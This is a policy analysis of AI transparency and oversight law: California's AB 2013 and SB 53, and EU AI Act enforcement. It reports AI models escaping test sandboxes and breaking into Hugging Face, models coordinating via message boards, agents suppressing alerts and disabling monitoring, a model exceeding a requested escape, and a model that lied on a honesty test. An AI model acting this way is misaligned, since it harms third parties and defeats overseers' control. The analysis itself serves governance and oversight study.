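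False entries are easier to detect than omissions because the checker knows what to look for. If a developer falsely lists a dataset, the checker can test the model for traces of it. A missing dataset could be anything, and the record gives no clue about where to start. Re-running segments can reveal hidden data without knowing what it is, but only if the checker chooses the right segments. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the checker repeats 20 at random. If the developer used hidden data in 100 of them, the chance of picking at least one is about

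1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

If it used hidden data in only five, the chance falls to 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%.

Synthetic data can also hide the origins of a model's training data. OpenAI says that unnamed internal and third-party models generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data. A perfect re-run of the training could confirm that this text went into the model, but it would not show what the models that wrote the text were trained on, so each of those models would need its own proof.

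Data owners have an advantage over a general checker because they know what to look for. They can plant unique strings, known as canaries, in their own text and later test whether a model has learned them. A developer that filters its data heavily may remove the strings, so failing to find them is only weak evidence that the text was not used.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Proof-of-training-data would give the checker a developer's data, settings and checkpoints, which are among its most valuable secrets. Even the general summaries required by AB 2013 led xAI to sue California in December 2025. According to PPC Land, xAI argued that the law takes trade secrets without compensation, compels speech and is too vague. Its complaint said that the disclosures would give competitors a "roadmap" to how it trains its models. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) reply in *What Data Was Your AI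 Trained On?* that the law requires general descriptions, not source code, model weights or trade secrets.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown that its own data was unusually sensitive, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" in the order. On vagueness, he thought the list of topics made the duty clear enough for now.

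The speech claim is stronger. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that US courts apply one of three tests when a law forces a company to speak. Few laws survive the strictest test. The most lenient allows factual, uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial public interest. Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare products, but he chose the middle test, which requires California to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, although it had not shown that it was likely to win.

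If the summaries are too vague to help anyone, California will find it harder to argue that they advance a substantial interest, but if it demands more detail, the trade-secret objection becomes more serious. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at the appeal hearing on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

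A company could confidentially give a regulator its full list of domains and datasets, and the regulator could confirm that the public summary matches it. The EU already relies on confidential channels for most of the AI Act's documentation duties, as Blankvoort and colleagues note. This would address much of the trade-secret objection, provided that the regulator can keep the files secure. But a novelist would still not learn whether a model had been trained on her book, because the European Commission has said that the AI Office will not investigate individual works. The Commission only recommends that companies tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain.

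Confidentiality may not resolve the speech objection in the United States either. The same appeals court blocked a California law that required online businesses to report on the risks their products posed to children, even though the reports would have gone to the attorney general and not the public. The court objected to making businesses give opinions about harm. A list of datasets is factual, so requiring one should be easier to defend.

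Courts can also let plaintiffs inspect training data, as a US court did in the copyright case *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* warns that an inspector who searches only for exact phrases could still miss a paraphrase or translation of the same work.

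## California's frontier AI law and its first two tests

AB 2013 covers what goes into a model, while another California law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), covers how much harm the most capable models could do and what their developers do to prevent it. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, as many had already promised in Seoul, and to follow it. The law's first two tests were a dispute in February over the wording of OpenAI's framework and a cyberattack that OpenAI's models carried out in July.

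### What the law requires

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand processors, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. Any company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

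Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

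A large frontier developer must:

- publish a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses them, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally;
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part;
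- send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets;
- report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

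Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish a basic transparency report. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator can compare it with the published one.

The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. These employees can notice a missing test result that an outsider would not know to ask for. They may report evidence of a violation, or of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done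 the same thing without the report. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments removed contractors from this protection.

The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the 3% the EU can impose. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only against large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but would not face this penalty.

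### "Trust but verify"

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts to suggest a different approach. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group based its principles on "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, while late ones may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The disclosures should also give legislators better evidence for later rules.

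The enacted law focuses much more on disclosure than on checking. It gives no official the right to test a model or inspect a developer's records. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would have required annual third-party audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the audit industry time to grow. The final text omits this requirement, although California has since passed separate laws on AI auditors. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

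Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but they want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the study's writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which helps administer the law, and another works for Anthropic, which is subject to it.

A developer's own records are the best evidence that it has passed 10²⁶ operations, but the legislature did consider whether outsiders could verify which companies the law covers. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can check that a developer meets them.

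### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the company's first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but chose the classification as a precaution because it could not rule it out.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged within days that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. The argument concerns one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For large-scale internal deployment of models rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". These are meant to stop a model from working against its developer, for instance by sabotaging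 research. The next column describes the risk, and a passage in it begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally, so a High rating was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI read the two columns together. In the system card, it called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

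The Midas Project has the more natural reading, because a company that wants to attach a condition to a safeguard can write it beside the safeguard. OpenAI's reading has some support, since each safeguard presumably answers a risk in the neighbouring column, and the passage on autonomy is the one that describes a model escaping OpenAI's controls. The two readings have these consequences:

| | Model has long-range autonomy | Model lacks long-range autonomy |
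|---|---|---|
| Midas Project's reading | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| OpenAI's reading | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |

The choice of reading matters only if the model lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test or threshold for this ability, and the evidence it published was mixed. OpenAI reported signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks, and US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of work. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in complex, multi-stage attack scenarios. So even someone who accepted OpenAI's reading could not establish whether the company had kept its promise.

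OpenAI applied the stricter classification when it could not rule out High cyber capability, but when it could not properly measure autonomy, it relied on proxies and judgement to conclude that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. It monitored how staff used the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment safeguards. If the duty applied, OpenAI's own account suggests that the company had not met it.

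An auditor with full access could have examined the monitoring and run more tests of autonomy. To decide whether OpenAI was in breach, though, the auditor would still have had to choose between the two readings and know how many users make a deployment "large-scale". A checkable promise might read: "before more than 100 employees use a model rated High in cybersecurity, we will install a monitor that can block its actions in real time, however autonomous the model is." An auditor could verify this by counting the employees and testing the monitor.

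A numerical limit does not help if it is unclear which models it covers. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the example of xAI, which promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

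The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December, it appeared to have taken no public action over the allegation. If the state sued, a court would have to decide what the framework meant. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence.

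Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships. OpenAI could have settled this one by amending its framework before the release, since SB 53 lets companies change their promises if they publish the new version and their reasons. Companies can use this rule to correct badly worded promises, but also to weaken inconvenient ones. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate, much less detailed framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its fuller commitments in a voluntary policy. An auditor could probably confirm that Anthropic follows its SB 53 framework without learning much about the company's safety.

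### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI models that were taking an internal test of hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. The public learned about it in stages:

- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an automated attacker had breached its systems. It had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.
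- **20 July:** OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, in which it had paused an unreleased model that escaped a test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and explained that it had switched off their usual safety filters for the test.
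- **August:** OpenAI staff told a security conference that the models had cooperated with each other through message boards.
- **Late September:** After a wider review, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.
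- **30 September:** Attorney General Rob Bonta's office, which was already investigating the intrusion, served OpenAI with a subpoena covering other incidents as well (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).
- **16 November:** Bonta sued OpenAI. The complaint revealed that the company had told his office of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These were the company's own reports and not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

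Anthropic had disclosed a containment failure of its own. KQED describes an April test of the company's Mythos model, then at an early stage. A researcher asked it to escape from a sealed-off computer system and send a message. The model did so, then went beyond the request and reached the wider internet. Anthropic later reviewed its own test runs too. Such a review can find only what the company's logs recorded, and outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the company searched them. By the end of September, Bonta was "looking very closely" at both companies (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). The European Commission has been making its own inquiries.

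### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three depend on the harm done: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. Nobody reported any deaths or injuries at Hugging Face, or damage near $1 billion, so the intrusion met none of these three definitions.

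The remaining definition, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It does not apply when the deception occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is narrower than KQED reports. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack, and a model that deceived its developer during such a test might still fall within the definition.

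The facts disclosed in July described a break-in, not a deception of OpenAI, and on those facts the company had good grounds for concluding that it did not have to report. Later findings make the question harder. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The developer is the first to judge whether this showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first summary of them, with names removed, is not due until 2027.

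The 15-day reporting deadline is also weak because it starts only when the developer discovers an incident. Hugging Face noticed this one before OpenAI understood its part in it, and a developer that monitors its tests poorly will have fewer incidents to report. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but the victim of an attack may not know which company's model was responsible. The office must review reports from developers but can decide whether to review those from the public.

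### What disclosure added and what it could not prevent

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the source of the attack, which Hugging Face's announcement had not identified. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack, so outsiders could partly check OpenAI's account. They have no such check when a model misbehaves entirely inside its developer's network. Accounts of the attack still differ on some details. KQED describes more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, while the state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

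The disclosures also let critics compare the incident with OpenAI's published promises. The framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Calvin and the founder of the Midas Project both argued that the July models seemed to have reached it. Their argument depends on how novel the attack was and how well Hugging Face had defended itself, so an outsider would again need more precise definitions and more facts to assess it.

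Disclosure in July came too late to protect Hugging Face, but a broader duty to report might have produced an earlier warning. According to the complaint, OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. If OpenAI had noticed the access in early June and the law had covered it, a report would have reached the state before the July attack. The Office of Emergency Services would still have had no power under SB 53 to stop the tests.

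With his lawsuit, Bonta is trying to impose some control after the event by asking a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices. He relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that endangers a community. As IBTimes UK describes the suit, it does not include a separate claim under SB 53, but unfair competition law covers unlawful practices and so can draw on other statutes. The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company much more.

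The state says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports, and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

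OpenAI's complaint about being singled out points to a problem with voluntary disclosure. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not show that they had none. If disclosing incidents attracts investigations and silence does not, companies have a reason to keep quiet. A duty to disclose that applied to all of them would reduce this disadvantage, provided that someone could detect unreported incidents.

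### OpenAI's request to widen the law

On 21 August, a month after its disclosure, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation, to catch any that hacked into other computers or reached confidential data. It also wanted tighter cybersecurity rules at every stage of development, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

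Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025, when it warned Newsom that young companies often could not absorb compliance costs that large ones could. The request also let OpenAI present itself to regulators and investors as a supporter of safety soon after a serious failure. Kimura accepted that the rules might be necessary even if they also helped OpenAI commercially.

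How much the rules would protect OpenAI from competition depends on who has to follow them. Rules that applied only to developers with revenues above $500 million would exempt start-ups and give OpenAI little protection. But if the rules covered every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a young firm with just one such model could face costs that OpenAI has already paid.

Mandatory monitoring would address the failure to notice incidents, which a longer list of reportable events would not. But the developer would hold the logs of its own tests, so a regulator or auditor could verify that it had reported everything only if the law gave them access.

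## The EU AI Act and the Commission's power to inspect models

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator access to developers' records and models, which California's SB 53 does not. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the companies behind general-purpose AI models, test the models, order changes and impose fines. Its AI Office carries out most of this work. By early December, the Commission had sent formal questions to dozens of companies and was reportedly preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, but it had not announced any fines or model tests under its new powers.

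### What companies must document

The Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model, usually the company that develops it and offers it on the EU market. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep a technical file on how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. The AI Office can request this file at any time. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the file covers the model's architecture, data, computing resources and energy consumption. Providers must also give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They must have a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary discussed earlier.

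Developers who release a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the technical file or the information for other companies, unless the model poses "systemic risk". This is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission is reviewing the Act's threshold.

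Providers of these models must also run and document evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on.

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that companies should estimate the total before the main training run starts, since they plan their computing in advance. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. Companies may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30%. That leaves some doubt near the line: a provider that estimates 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP may really use as much as

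1.3 × 8.0 × 10²⁴ = 1.04 × 10²⁵,

which is over the threshold. The guidelines therefore tell providers below the line to keep monitoring their use. They must count the computation that went into private synthetic data, including samples they threw away, but not the computation spent on evaluations or failed experiments. An outsider who wanted to check the total would need records showing what each batch of processor time was for.

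A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may contest the extra duties by arguing that the model is not among the most capable, but not by arguing that safeguards make a capable model harmless. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" is too broad to check. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns the Act's duties into more specific commitments. The Code is voluntary and has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a form for the technical file, so that the AI Office receives the same information from every company that uses it, and the copyright chapter covers copyright policy.

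The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it write a general safety framework and a report on each model. The AI evaluation organisation METR wrote a sample framework, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), with sections on monitoring a model after release, using outside assessors, and deciding what goes into a model report and when to update it.

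The Code also requires qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate these models. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a charity that grades AI companies on safety, evaluators must have adequate access, which may include the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. A company can skip outside evaluation if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Because so few qualified evaluators are available, a regulator may find it hard to tell whether a company made a reasonable effort to find one.

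About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code in August 2025, according to Kroet (2025). The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and the list contains no major Chinese developer, although the Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU.

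The Commission says in its guidelines that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, though signing does not prove compliance. Other companies must explain how they meet the Act by different means, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and access. The Commission may also reduce a fine for a company that has carried out its commitments under the Code. This approach rewards signatories before anyone has verified their conduct, but it also gives the AI Office a definite list of commitments to check.

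### From a question to a fine

Suppose a provider tells the AI Office that it tested a model before release and that the score was below the limit. Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request the documents behind this claim and any other information it needs to assess compliance, which could include a log of every run of the test. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach first. The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

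If the answer is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of EU member states. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* also allows it to do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly when the Act's scientific panel of outside experts raises a formal alert. The Office could repeat test T or design a better one, using its own staff or independent experts. Before asking for access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

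The European Commission can also require changes. *Article 93* lets it order a provider to complete its documentation even if the Commission has not evaluated the model. To order safeguards against a systemic risk, however, it needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can take the most drastic measure, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, without such an evaluation, but the measure must still be necessary and appropriate.

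A provider can instead offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Christoph, a technology governance researcher, compares this with settlements in EU competition law and warns that accepting vague assurances would show companies that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

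The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets a single ceiling for fines of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined if it intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives false or incomplete information, ignores a required measure or refuses access. Christoph instead gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that withhold information or access, while The Indian Express gives a range that reaches 7%. The 1% tier seems to come from a different article. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that this tier covers false information about AI systems, not general-purpose models.

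The distinction affects a company's incentive to disclose a breach. A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million for breaking a safety duty and another €600 million for hiding the evidence. If the lower tier applied to concealment, the second fine would be at most €200 million, and a company with a serious breach might prefer to say nothing.

### What evaluators can see

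Under the Act, the Commission may seek access to a model through an API (the connection that lets customers' software use the model) or by other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, requires the Commission to specify the access it wants and the deadline for each evaluation. It also allows the Commission to set minimum speeds so that a slow connection does not prevent proper testing.

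The regulation lists several forms of access. Each could help with a different part of the claim about model M:

| Access | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Whether the file under examination is the one the company tested |
| Source code | How filters and other software change the model's answers |
| Hosting infrastructure | Whether customers receive the model described in the safety report |
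| Inspecting and changing the system's state while it runs | Whether the model behaves differently when it appears to recognise a test |
| Internal access, up to the level employees have | Whether unreleased versions or tools give different results |

The regulation gives employee-level access only as an example, so the Commission can request more. It also forbids providers from imposing technical or other limits that would materially impede the evaluation. This addresses outside evaluators' complaint that usage caps and safety filters spoil their results.

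The Commission may also tell a provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the Commission's questions could prepare its next model for them, or recognise the evaluators and give them special treatment. But providers also use logs to detect theft, and would have less evidence if someone copied the weights through an evaluator's account while logging was off. The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping its own protected record, but the regulation does not require one.

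The AI Office would still need the company's records under Article 91 to find out how many times the company ran test T. The power to evaluate a model does not itself allow the Office to search the developer's premises. According to Mondaq, the Office can interview people and inspect company premises, but only for AI systems that it supervises. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so an inspection of ChatGPT might uncover relevant records.

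### Who does the testing

When the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with a provider, and their contracts with that provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. The provider can object to them, and the Commission can dismiss an expert who is no longer independent or fails to protect secrets.

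A recent contract with a developer does not automatically disqualify anyone. This is probably sensible, because the people best able to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. Irregular, for example, tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI and was Anthropic's partner in evaluations that went wrong this summer. A ban on recent contracts would exclude such firms, but a lenient rule could let a developer's paid testers judge its compliance. The Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel directly, which may give it some experts without commercial ties.

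### Urgent orders and the right to reply

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A company might challenge the legal basis for such an order because the power appears in the implementing regulation, while the Act's articles on evaluations and fines authorise the Commission to adopt only detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. A committee gave an opinion on the regulation before the Commission adopted it, but only the Court of Justice can settle whether the legal basis is valid.

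Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, under confidentiality terms. The provider receives a redacted version of the documents the findings mention. The Commission can require anyone who claims a passage is confidential to justify the claim and describe what they have removed. If they do not, it may treat the passage as not confidential. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

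These rules let the accused company test the evidence without exposing other companies' secrets. The public still has to trust the Commission's account of most of what it finds.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

Before August, the Commission depended on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without reaching an agreement on access, although the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

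In late July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic's had entered three organisations' systems, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had briefed the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries.

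On 9 October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called a meeting of the scientific panel. Punto Informatico reports that the incidents she listed also involved Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. By then the Commission had confirmed that it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, among other companies, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

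Accounts differ on when the Commission asked about the incidents themselves. Bloomberg dates these questions to October. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that they went out on the Friday before her visit to Lisbon. That Friday was 6 November. Her statement is probably the better evidence. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe.

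Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. To fine a company for not reporting an incident it had failed to notice, the Commission would have to show that the company had been at least negligent in its monitoring.

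The EU's reporting duty is nevertheless wider than California's. The guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as reportable, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company. They do not require an injury or a billion dollars of damage. The Hugging Face intrusion probably qualifies, although the guidelines could be read to cover only attacks on the model and its infrastructure.

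The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### Does the research exemption cover a model under test?

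The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to a second exclusion in the Act's scope provision. Some lawyers conclude that a model still being tested falls outside the Act, even if it attacks another company.

According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. This reading would cover the damage at Hugging Face, but it is less useful for prevention because the duty to contain a model would begin only after it had escaped.

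The Commission has stronger arguments in the Act and its own guidelines. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the duty to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as its sale and use. The word "development" would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. The guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, and a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends. Together, these suggest that a company preparing a model for the EU market must manage the model's risks from the beginning. They give much less support for covering a model that the company never releases. The guidelines are also not binding, so a court could reject the Commission's reading.

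The answer may therefore differ between two models in the same test. OpenAI attributed the July attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market at the time, an exemption for models not yet on the market should not cover it. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover the unreleased model.

The safety duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained its power to fine only in August 2026, after the July incidents. It says it will enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 against companies that are not fully compliant on that date. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that this does not allow a fine for what happened in July. The Commission would have a stronger case if it examined what they did afterwards, and KultureGeek reports that it has asked how they changed their risk assessments. It has five years from a breach to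 impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years.

### Staff, expertise and pressure from Washington

When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for about 100 staff, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Birou pentru Inteligență Artificială inaugurat la Bruxelles*. They were to promote the use of AI as well as write codes and enforce the law. Christoph wrote in May that the unit for models with systemic risk was small and that there were even fewer qualified outside evaluators. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Recent amendments to the Act have given the Office more AI systems to supervise.

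The scientific panel adds expertise, but its membership must also meet geographical quotas. Zenner (2025) explains in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that 80% of the 60 seats must go to experts from the EU or four associated countries. That leaves 12 for the rest of the world, including the United States, where several leading developers are based. Each member state should also have at least one expert if a suitable candidate exists. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, would have preferred to choose people with direct experience testing frontier models outside the companies that develop them. National representation may help governments accept the panel's advice, but it does not improve the panel's ability to detect hidden capabilities in models.

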